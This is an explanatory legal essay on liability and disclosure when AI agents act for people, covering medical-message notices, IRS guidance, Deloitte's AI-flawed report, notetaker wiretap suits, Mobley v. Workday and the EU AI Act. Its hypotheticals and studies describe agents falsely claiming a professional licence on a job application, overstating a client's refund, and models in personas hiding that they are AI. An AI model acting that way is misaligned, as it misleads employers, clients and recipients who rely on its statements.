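The duty doesn't cover administrative matters such as billing and appointments, and it doesn't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. So if an agent tells a patient that her blood test is normal, the clinic must either have a nurse or doctor read the message or tell the patient that AI generated it.

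This may lead clinics to skip review, even though it looks like an incentive to review messages. Suppose a clinic sends 200 such messages a day and a nurse needs one minute to read each. Reading them all takes three hours and twenty minutes, while adding a standard notice takes no time. A busy clinic may well choose the notice and leave the patient to decide how far to trust the message. If it chooses review, the law doesn't require the nurse to sign anything, and the patient won't learn that AI was involved.

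Review by a professional may also catch fewer errors than patients would hope. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes a legislator's account of a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased AI model. The study tested diagnosis rather than message review, but the result suggests that a wrong answer from an AI can mislead a qualified reader.

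The legislator, Bonta, cited the study in support of another bill, AB 1979. As amended in July 2026, the bill would forbid clinics to let AI perform on its own any clinical function that requires a licence, but would still allow reminders and other messages that involve no professional judgment. It was still before the legislature in August. California already allows only licensed humans to practise medicine, but doctors there have no general duty to tell patients that they use AI.

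A doctor who breaks the notice rule answers to the medical board. A licensed facility may face a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation (Wrigley, 2024, *California AB 3030*). Neither measure compensates the patient. If a false message makes her stop taking a medicine she needs, she must bring an ordinary malpractice claim, and a notice wouldn't excuse the clinic's carelessness.

### Tax advisers

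On 24 June 2026, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) office that disciplines tax advisers issued its first guidance on generative AI. The guidance applies existing professional standards, known as Circular 230, and creates no new ones. They require a tax practitioner to take care that what she tells a client or the IRS about a federal tax matter is correct.

The guidance requires practitioners to "thoroughly review" AI-created documents, including the facts, citations and calculations, before they reach a client or the IRS (quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments, *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*). Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use* (2026) gives the same account. A tax practitioner can't replace the review with a notice, as California's clinics can.

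One passage goes too far if read literally, because it warns that relying on an AI system may be unreasonable if its internal logic is opaque. Every large language model is opaque in this sense, since not even its developers can fully explain a particular answer. The passage makes more sense alongside the advice to treat AI text as a first draft. An adviser who recalculates a refund from the client's documents is relying on her own arithmetic, so she doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer.

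The guidance barely covers telling clients that AI is involved, except in billing. Firms should pass on savings from AI openly and describe the AI work "in general or specific terms as needed". Leaders of a firm must also set up procedures and train staff. The IRS can discipline them if they fail to take reasonable steps through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence, so a manager who was only slightly careless would not be disciplined. These penalties affect the practitioner's career but do not compensate the client, who must still claim any lost money from her.

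### Deloitte's refund

The IRS guidance cites an Australian case as a warning. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, to review the computer system that enforces the conditions of welfare payments. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, contained invented quotations attributed to a judge, references to reports that didn't exist, and books credited to the wrong authors.

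Deloitte had put its name to the report and the department had published it, but neither found the errors. A welfare academic found them and reported them to a journalist. The journalist's questions prompted Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, to email Deloitte asking for an answer by the end of the day.

The department published a corrected version in October. According to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, Deloitte now disclosed in an appendix that part of the work had involved a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department had licensed the tool and ran it on its own systems. Approving or supplying the software doesn't help a client much if nobody tells it which pages to check.

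Deloitte refunded 97,587 Australian dollars for the report, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Greens are a political party and were attacking the firm, but CFO Dive reported a similar figure from the department. The refund was about 22% of the price, so taxpayers still paid roughly 342,000 dollars.

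A partial refund is defensible if the errors affected only the references. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said that the substance and recommendations stood, and the work had included a detailed examination of computer code, which doesn't depend on footnotes. But a critic quoted by Graphic Online inferred from the changes that a claim in the original had never rested on any particular source. The immigration lawyer in *Lnu* met the same objection when he replaced invented cases with real ones. The *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed further corrections in February 2026, which casts doubt on the first round.

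Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October. The letterhead carries a standard notice that an approved scheme limits the firm's liability. Such schemes cap the damages that Australian professionals can owe, so a client with a very large loss might not recover all of it.

### Dana's promise of a refund

Dana's agent told her client to expect $3,800 when the right figure was $1,300. If Dana were a certified public accountant, as the agent claimed in her job application, the IRS guidance would apply directly, and she would clearly have failed to review the figure before it was sent. But Circular 230 mainly covers lawyers, certified public accountants and *enrolled agents*, whom the IRS licenses. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not impose its licensing rules on people who only prepare tax returns. Unless Dana has some other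 qualification, the IRS probably can't discipline her for the email.

That doesn't help her much against the client. He could still cite the guidance in a negligence case as evidence of what careful tax advisers do, and she skipped a check it calls for.

Separately, federal penalties for misusing tax information apply to anyone in the business of preparing returns. The protected information includes even a client's name, if he supplied it for his return. Dana gave one agent access to her whole mailbox and told it to apply for jobs. If an employer had asked for a work sample, the agent might have attached a real client's return.

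No general rule required Dana to tell her client that AI wrote the email, although Utah has a disclosure duty for some regulated occupations. A notice like the one California patients receive might have led him to phone her before he paid the deposit on the car, but it would not have corrected the figure.

California's distinction between clinical and administrative messages would have been more useful to Dana, but it is hard to turn into an instruction. She told the agent to answer "routine questions", and "How is my tax return going?" sounds routine, even though the answer could be risky. If she had told it "never state an amount, a deadline or a tax rule without asking me", the agent could have replied that the return was in progress without mentioning the $3,800.

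Dana doesn't owe her client the missing $2,500. A reasonable client would read the email as a prediction of what the government would pay, not as a promise that Dana would make up the difference. His loss is the $1,000 deposit. If Dana had charged $400 for the return and refunded the same share of her fee as Deloitte did, he would get about $89, far less than he lost.

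## Who answers when agents deal with employers?

An applicant answers for what her agent tells an employer, and an employer usually answers for what its employees' agents tell other people in the course of their work. Developers mostly aren't parties to these disputes, but a federal judge in California has let job applicants sue the company behind a widely used hiring system.

### Applications the applicant hasn't read

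An agent that applies for jobs searches the listings, compares them with the user's CV, fills in each employer's form and writes a cover letter. The screening questions are probably the riskiest part. A form may ask "Are you a certified public accountant?" and accept only yes or no. Dana's CV mentioned a preparation course for the exam, and an agent told to find her work might well answer yes to keep her application under consideration.

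In a survey by the research firm Gartner at the end of 2024, 39% of job candidates said they had used AI while applying. That figure includes people who asked a chatbot to tidy up a sentence, so it shows little about the use of agents. The number of applications may be a better sign of that. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications through LinkedIn had risen more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute.

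Some employers have changed how they hire. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person interview round. Anthropic at first asked applicants not to use AI in their applications. In July 2025 it began to let them use AI to polish their applications, but not in live interviews unless the company said otherwise.

These employers are partly worried about software that listens to a video interview and displays suggested answers. An applicant who uses it can hardly claim she didn't know what it wrote, because she reads the words aloud. If she says she managed twelve people when she has never managed anyone, she is lying, even if the software wrote the sentence.

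### What a false answer costs

Most private employees in the United States work *at will*, so either side can end the job at any time for any lawful reason. An employer that discovers a false answer can therefore usually withdraw the offer or dismiss the employee without proving that she lied. Application forms also commonly include a declaration that the answers are true and that a false one is grounds for dismissal, and Dana's agent may have ticked the box for that declaration too.

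An employee whose contract protects her from dismissal at will isn't much safer. General contract law often lets someone cancel a contract if they reasonably relied on a false statement about an important fact, even if the other side made the statement innocently.

The difference between a knowing and a careless misstatement matters more when the employer wants damages or a prosecutor wants a conviction. Fraud normally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or had no confidence that it was true. On Tuesday night Dana didn't know the statement existed. The employer could argue that she let software submit answers as true without reading them, and so claimed to have a basis for them that she knew she lacked. But she never decided to say anything about this qualification, so carelessness seems the better description.

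Courts treat a knowing lie differently, as an English case shows. Jon Andrewes became chief executive of a hospice after inventing university degrees, and went to prison for two years. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court restored an order confiscating £96,737 from him, reasoning that it was fair to take the extra pay his lies had earned him.

Dana's position changed on Thursday, when she read the application. If she takes the job without correcting the application, her case will be much closer to Andrewes's than to a careless applicant's. American states also reserve the title "certified public accountant" for licence holders, so repeating the claim at the interview could cause her separate legal trouble.

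She should correct it in writing before the interview: "My application says I am a certified public accountant. I am not. I took a preparation course but have not sat the exam." She may lose the interview, but if the job doesn't require the licence, the employer might still want to meet her.

Silence could also cost her money years later. Suppose she gets the job at $5,000 a month, and the employer later fires her illegally because of her age. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that an employer generally stops owing lost pay from the date it discovers serious wrongdoing by the employee, if it can show that it would have fired her for that alone. If the employer found the false claim three months after firing her, and the court ruled after twenty months, she might recover $15,000 instead of $100,000. A false answer she noticed and left in place would almost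 certainly count as wrongdoing, though one she never saw might not.

No American court seems to have ruled yet on an applicant who blamed an AI agent for a false answer.

### When an employee's agent writes at work

Omar manages a warehouse and lets an agent answer his work email without reviewing its replies. The agent tells a customer that a late order will arrive on Friday. Omar's job title and company address give the customer good reason to think he can make such promises, so the company is probably bound by the promise. The company may also be vicariously liable if it was careless to make the promise and the customer lost money as a result.

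A company that bans AI agents could still be answerable to the customer if an employee uses one. An employee who does his job in a forbidden way is usually still doing his job, and the customer can't see the company's policy. The company could, however, discipline Omar for breaking the ban.

If the agent writes to Omar's manager, the company itself is the recipient. Suppose the agent reports that Omar has inspected the forklifts when he hasn't. The company could dismiss him at will, but if he has a union contract that requires good cause, it matters whether he knew about the report. Knowingly filing a false safety report would usually justify dismissal. Failing to read an agent's email might justify only a warning, especially if the company supplied the agent and allowed it to send messages unreviewed.

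Messages to colleagues raise a harder problem. Suppose a 61-year-old packer asks for a place on a training course, and Omar's agent replies that the course is "better suited to younger staff". The packer would normally use that sentence as evidence of Omar's motive. If Omar never read the email, it is weak evidence of what he thought, but the agent has still refused her a place because of her age. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Elsewhere, the packer might have to argue that the company let the agent make the decision and must accept the agent's reasons as its own. Courts have not settled whether a message can prove a discriminatory motive if the person it was sent for never read it.

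### The remark about a "strapping young man"

AI can also get an employer into trouble by accurately reporting what people said. In February 2025, Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at Marathon Engineering in New Jersey, lost her job in a remote meeting that Fireflies.ai, an AI notetaker, was recording. Her colleagues kept talking after she left the call, and the notetaker later gave her a transcript that included that part, according to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026). In it, somebody hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination on 12 August 2026.

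The company can't blame the notetaker for the remark, because a human made it. It could object to the recording, but New Jersey generally requires only one participant's consent. If a colleague who stayed on the call started the notetaker, that person's consent probably covered the rest of the conversation. If Waninger started it, her consent would be a poor basis for recording a conversation she had left.

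### Whose consent does a recorder need?

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one participant consents, unless it is made to commit a separate crime or tort, so an employee can usually consent to her own notetaker. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and that a further section of California law covers certain mobile and cordless calls.

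An employee outside California may still have to follow California's rule. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state's Supreme Court applied it to a brokerage that recorded calls in Atlanta with clients in California. So if Omar works in a state that requires only one person's consent and has a video call with four customers in Los Angeles, he should ask all four for consent before he turns on a notetaker. California allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, so the call could cost $20,000 even if none of the customers lost anything. Omar would be recording as part of his job, so his employer would probably have to answer for it too.

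Someone who uses a hidden assistant in a job interview takes a similar risk, because the software has to capture the interviewer's voice. An interviewer in California who hasn't agreed to this might have a claim against the applicant.

Visible notetakers at least give people a chance to object. Granola captures sound from the user's own computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. A class action filed in July 2026, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, alleges that the company advertises this as an advantage. Granola can notify others of the recording through chat messages and video watermarks, but according to the complaint, customers have to turn these on. Leaving them off may be convenient for the employee, but then it is much harder to show that the other people consented.

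### The suit against Otter.ai

In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, a company that sells a popular AI notetaker. He had no account with Otter, but he says another participant's notetaker recorded him on a call without his consent, and that Otter used such recordings to train its models. His case is now part of *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, which combines four proposed class actions in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

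Otter's main defence is that it merely provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. On this view, the notetaker is like a tape recorder belonging to someone in the meeting, and Otter is not an outsider listening in. Judge Eumi Lee rejected this defence for now on 13 August 2026. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs could argue Otter was a third-party eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes.

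Training also matters to the federal claim. Otter could rely on the account holder's consent unless it made the recording in order to commit a separate wrong, and Lee found it plausible that Otter had done so. This exception needs careful limits, because if the recording itself counted as the wrong, one person's consent would never be enough. A later, unauthorised use of the conversation fits the exception better, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that Otter recorded people for that purpose.

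The core federal and Californian wiretapping claims are going ahead, along with claims under an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). O'Connell reports that the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, and that calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough.

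Judge Lee has let the plaintiffs try to prove their case, but has not found that Otter broke the law. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Clifford Chance therefore overstates the ruling when it writes that the court held Otter to be an eavesdropper.

In January 2026 a federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois took a more favourable view of AI on phone calls, dismissing federal wiretap claims against RingCentral, a phone service, and its customer Heartland Dental over AI that analysed patients' calls. JD Supra's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* reports that the software fell within an exception for communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The judge also held that Heartland could not be liable simply for buying the service. The two rulings conflict less than they seem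 to, because RingCentral carried the calls itself, while Otter's notetaker joins meetings that usually run on another company's service.

Otter tells account holders in its terms to "make sure you have the necessary permissions". O'Connell infers that the customer's firm is responsible for consent, and he warns that people could sue the firm directly. The warning is sensible, but no customer is a defendant in the Otter case, so Lee's order doesn't cover what an employer owes when its employee invites the notetaker. Brewer never agreed to the terms, so they can't take away his claim against Otter.

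### *Mobley v. Workday*

Employers use agents of their own to sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday, whose software collects and screens applications for other companies. Every application failed. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

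Workday argued that federal discrimination laws, which apply to employers, did not cover it because it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she read those words to mean that an outside company can itself be liable if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this.

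Workday replied that the words only make employers liable for their agents. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's*, in which the Ninth Circuit had refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin answered that the reasons for sparing supervisors didn't apply to a company like Workday. Those reasons were that supervisors have limited resources and that their employer tightly controls them.

She tested the argument with an example in which a vendor builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. It seemed, then, that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

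Lin also saw no reason to treat "an automated agent" differently from a human one, because what matters is the function the employer has delegated. The possible agent in *Mobley* is still Workday, a company that can consent to a role and pay damages. Lin's reasoning doesn't make software a legal agent under the American Law Institute's definition.

Under Lin's reasoning, Workday would not be liable as an agent if an employer chose all the criteria and the software merely applied them, as a spreadsheet does when an employer uses it to sort applicants by age. She rejected a separate theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that the company finds workers for employers.

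In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, which people with similar claims must choose to join (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The claim alleges *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

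Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might qualify. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination didn't justify keeping people from being told about the case. She left open which scores count as a recommendation. One of the tools rates a candidate's skills as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and it isn't obvious that a rating of "good" is a refusal to recommend someone.

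Lin has since rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, although two federal appeals courts have accepted that argument, HR Dive reports. In July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still end the age claim later. In June, she also let claims under California's discrimination law continue, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state.

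More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to turn them on, and that it "made none of the decisions". The hearing on the collective is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. If Workday wins, each member would have to sue alone, which few people would do over one lost job application. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent.

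### Could an employer sue the developer of an applicant's agent?

Lin's reasoning seems at first to fit the company behind Dana's agent. Dana handed over a task that applicants usually do themselves, and instead of just copying out her CV, the software chose to claim a qualification she didn't have. The gap that worried Lin is there too. Dana didn't know about the false claim and the developer probably didn't intend it, so neither committed ordinary fraud.

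But Lin filled that gap with the words "any agent" in laws that regulate employers. Dana isn't an employer, and no similar statute makes an applicant's helpers liable for a false CV. The deceived employer would need an ordinary tort claim against the developer, such as negligent misrepresentation, which would be hard to win for a purely financial loss. The developer could also cite *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping agent as the user's tool, though only under a hacking statute.

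The argument that Workday was an employment agency failed, but it may be more promising against the developer of an applicant's agent. Title VII, the federal law against discrimination by race, sex and religion, defines an employment agency to include anyone who regularly undertakes to "procure for employees opportunities to work for an employer". A company whose agent finds vacancies and applies for them comes fairly close to that description. If its software steered women away from better-paid jobs, they might be able to sue the developer. The argument would not help an employer who had interviewed an accountant without a licence.

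No court has ruled on either kind of claim against the developer of an applicant's AI agent. For now the employer's practical remedy is against Dana, and the easiest step is to ask for her licence number before the interview.

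## Must the recipient be told that an AI is speaking?

In the European Union, the recipient must usually be told, and since 2 August 2026 the company that builds the agent has had to ensure that this happens. In the United States, a few states require certain businesses and professionals to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A private person whose agent writes to a shop or a neighbour generally has no such duty. Separate rules apply to court filings and messages to patients.

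### The European rule

Article 50(1) of the AI Act says that *providers* of AI systems that deal directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty also binds providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

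The start date caused some confusion because the EU postponed other parts of the act in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the package extended the deadline for only one Article 50 duty, putting machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. The extension covered only systems already on the market and ended on 2 December.

In July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines under which agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Developers often can't know in advance whether an agent will interact with a human. In that case, they must build it to identify itself wherever human contact is reasonably likely, including in messages to companies, since an employee may read them.

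The Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top. Signing it "Dana's assistant" wouldn't be enough, because an assistant could be human. A sentence in the terms of service or a mark hidden in the file wouldn't be enough either. One clear notice before the first exchange usually suffices, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice and legal assistance. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI if the other person asks or seems confused about it.

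Developers can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and people's general awareness that AI agents exist doesn't count. An email from Dana's own account could hardly qualify.

Under the guidelines, Article 50(1) requires no notice if a human has properly reviewed the agent's text and sent it as the recipient's main contact. The mere possibility of review is not enough, so notice is still required when a user approves forty messages a day without reading them. The developer has the duty to ensure that notice, but sees only that the user approved the messages.

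Dana herself has almost no duty to disclose the AI. As a freelancer she counts as a deployer, but the act's disclosure rules for deployers concern deepfakes, systems that read people's emotions or sort them by biometric data, and published text on matters of public interest. Her email to a client involves none of these. If she deleted the AI label before sending the email, a regulator would have no obvious ground to fine her under Article 50. The developer must keep the notice effective after the product is on sale, so it has good reason to make the label hard to remove.

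Suppose Dana's agent writes to her neighbour about a broken fence. This is purely personal use, so Dana isn't a deployer. The developer isn't exempt, though, so the neighbour should still get a notice that an AI is writing. The developer of a free, open-source agent has the same duty, but anyone who runs the agent on their own computer can remove the notice from the code.

The requirement to name the person behind the agent is open to challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission added the naming requirement in guidelines, which don't have the force of the act itself. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would become applicable only after formal adoption in every official language. The Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency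 obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now has 23 of the 24 language versions, with Romanian missing.

A developer that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcing.

### American state laws

Utah has two disclosure duties. One, in section 13-77-103 of the Utah Code, requires a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the customer asks. The question has to be "clear and unambiguous". "Am I talking to a person or a computer?" would qualify, but "Who is this?" might not.

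The second duty applies even if the recipient doesn't ask. People in occupations that the state's Department of Commerce regulates must prominently disclose the use of AI when it provides their services in a "high-risk" exchange. The term covers collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personal advice that somebody could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. They must give the notice in writing before a written exchange starts, or aloud at the start of a spoken one. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) replaced an earlier Utah law that applied to regulated occupations more broadly.

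The definitions have odd effects. This duty seems not to cover lawyers, even though the list of high-risk exchanges includes legal advice, because Utah's Supreme Court licenses them and the Department of Commerce does not regulate them. The department does regulate licensed accountants. If Dana worked in Utah and really were a certified public accountant, her agent would have had to identify itself before discussing her client's refund. She is not one, despite the claim in her job application, so she probably owes the client no notice unless he asks.

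A business in Utah can avoid the question of which duty applies by having its AI clearly identify itself as an AI at the outset and throughout, because the state then takes no enforcement action under the disclosure section. If a business breaks the rule, a court can order it to hand over the money it made and pass that money to the people it harmed.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of a message in order to influence a sale or a vote. It defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, the work of something other than a person. Dana writes some of her own emails, so her account probably isn't a bot, and she never set out to deceive anyone. A newer California law, in force since January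 2026, requires notices from *companion chatbots*, which people use for friendship or emotional support, but doesn't cover agents that run errands.

These laws mostly protect customers from businesses. Suppose Dana and Marco, the laptop seller, both live in Utah and both use agents. If Dana asks whether Marco's agent is human, he must tell her, but the disclosure section does not require her to answer the same question, because she isn't a supplier. Nor does it cover her letter about the fence, which isn't a consumer transaction.

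Federal law restricts artificial-voice calls to mobile phones, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The caller normally needs the recipient's consent beforehand, and the call must begin by identifying who is responsible for it, which a caller could do without mentioning AI. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500. An agent's call to a plumber's mobile to book a repair could fall under this rule, while a call to a restaurant's landline generally would not.

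Desai and Riedl conclude that the general law of agency encourages people to disclose that they are using an AI agent but doesn't require it. They propose building disclosure into these agents anyway, partly to address fears of secret dealing. They also expect some businesses to demand disclosure, because a shop may want to know whether customers' agents cause more returns and chargebacks than the customers themselves do.

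### What developers tell their models

Where no statute applies, the recipient depends largely on how the developer has trained the model. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and should never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. Both rules protect recipients as well as users, but neither requires Claude to volunteer that it is an AI.

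Ghostwriting is harder to classify. The constitution applies its honesty rules to Claude's own sincere statements, so a persuasive essay that a user has requested isn't a lie. An email that begins "Hi, it's Dana" looks similar if Dana reads it and sends it. But if Claude is answering her mail alone, a client might write back, "Did you work out this figure yourself?" Answering "yes" would deceive him even under Dana's name, because he is asking sincerely and only Claude is there to answer.

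OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version rests on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. An agent that let a client believe he was hearing from Dana would seem to go against both values.

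The recipient still has a weak position in OpenAI's scheme. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source, with the company's own rules first, then developers' and then users'. Text that reaches the model through a tool, such as an incoming email, has no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. This is sensible, because otherwise any stranger could take control of an agent by writing to it. But it also means the agent may ignore a recipient who writes "please tell me if you are an AI", even if any answer it gives should be honest.

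Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking has hardly changed, but he regrets that users can now override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Previously, nobody could. Users still can't override the rules against breaking the law. If Dana worked in the EU and told an OpenAI agent to drop its AI label, the agent should therefore refuse where doing so would put OpenAI in breach of Article 50.

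These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's set of tests for measuring the difference.

### What agents disclose in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of products, predates the European rule. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally left disclosure to those businesses.

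Agents also varied in how they identified themselves to websites. Seven published stable technical details that a site could use to recognise them. Six used Chrome-like browser identifiers and ordinary home or local network addresses, which made their visits look human. The developer of one agent, Browser Use, advertised that it browses "like a human". Even when an agent identifies itself to a website, the person who later reads the form it submitted may not know that an AI filled it in.

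Staufer and colleagues conclude that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default, but this goes a little further than their evidence. They read public documents and asked the companies for corrections, but did not test the agents. An agent might identify itself in every email even if its developer never documented this, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The figure of 21 is better evidence that developers had paid little attention to disclosure.

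Fewer studies test whether models actually disclose that they are AI. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Alex Diep assigned professional roles to 16 open-weight models and asked them where their expertise came from, in 19,200 trials. When first asked, the models revealed that they were AI 30.8% of the time as financial advisers but only 3.5% of the time as neurosurgeons. Diep tested conversations rather than agents with email accounts, and newer models may do better. But an agent that writes as Dana is also playing a role, and the results suggest that a role can keep a model from disclosing that it is AI.

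Gemini's call to Woodward's car dealership is a better example because it began with a disclosure. The start of a call is an obvious moment for one, but an email agent that joins a conversation Dana began last week has no such moment unless its developer adds a label automatically.

### What disclosure does to trust

People who disclose that they use AI tend to get worse results. Xueming Luo and colleagues tested this on real sales calls in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). A financial company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a loan offer by phone from either a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as skilled staff and about four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by 79.7%.

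The customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable, though it performed just as well as when customers didn't know. Disclosing later in the call did less damage. A European company couldn't delay disclosure this way, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires notice by the first interaction.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied a different situation, in which a human does the work with AI's help. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people such as professors, analysts and designers who did or did not disclose using AI. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it. Students' trust in a professor who disclosed using AI for grading was 16% lower, and clients' trust in a graphic designer was 20% lower. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology,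 and about the same whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it. This gives users a reason to be honest, but only if they expect to be caught. Suppose a client's trust in Dana would fall by 16% if she disclosed her AI use and by 25% if someone else exposed it. She would then lose less trust on average by keeping quiet, unless the chance of exposure were above 64%, and for a well-written email it is probably far lower. A voluntary system would therefore tend to penalise the most honest users.

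Merely suspecting that someone is using AI can do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people chat with or without AI-suggested replies. People rated partners who used the suggestions as more cooperative, but gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using them. If nobody can tell who is using AI, some people who write every word themselves will also be trusted less, which is an argument for reliable labels.

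These experiments don't settle how recipients react to AI drafting compared with AI sending. Schilke and Reimann mostly studied the first and Luo's team the second, with different measures, so the gap between 16% and 79.7% doesn't measure the effect of removing the human. A direct test would send people the same email with one of two notices, "written with AI and checked by Dana" or "sent by Dana's AI agent, unread". Researchers seem to have run few such tests, although European law now depends on the distinction.

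Lower trust can also be justified. Dana's client, for example, trusted her email too much. Luo's experiment measured sales, which were what the company wanted, but some customers who hung up may have been better off without the loan.

### The user's reasons for keeping quiet

A recipient who knows that an AI wrote to him can judge how far to rely on the message, ask to speak to the human before he commits himself, and decide how much effort a reply deserves. He may also want to know where his reply is going. When Dana's client answers a question about his income, he thinks he is telling his accountant, but he is also giving the information to a software company.

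However, a label can reveal something private about the user. A man who has difficulty speaking after a stroke might use an agent to phone his landlord about a repair. The landlord may hang up if the agent says it is an AI, and the man would have to disclose his disability to explain why he needs it.

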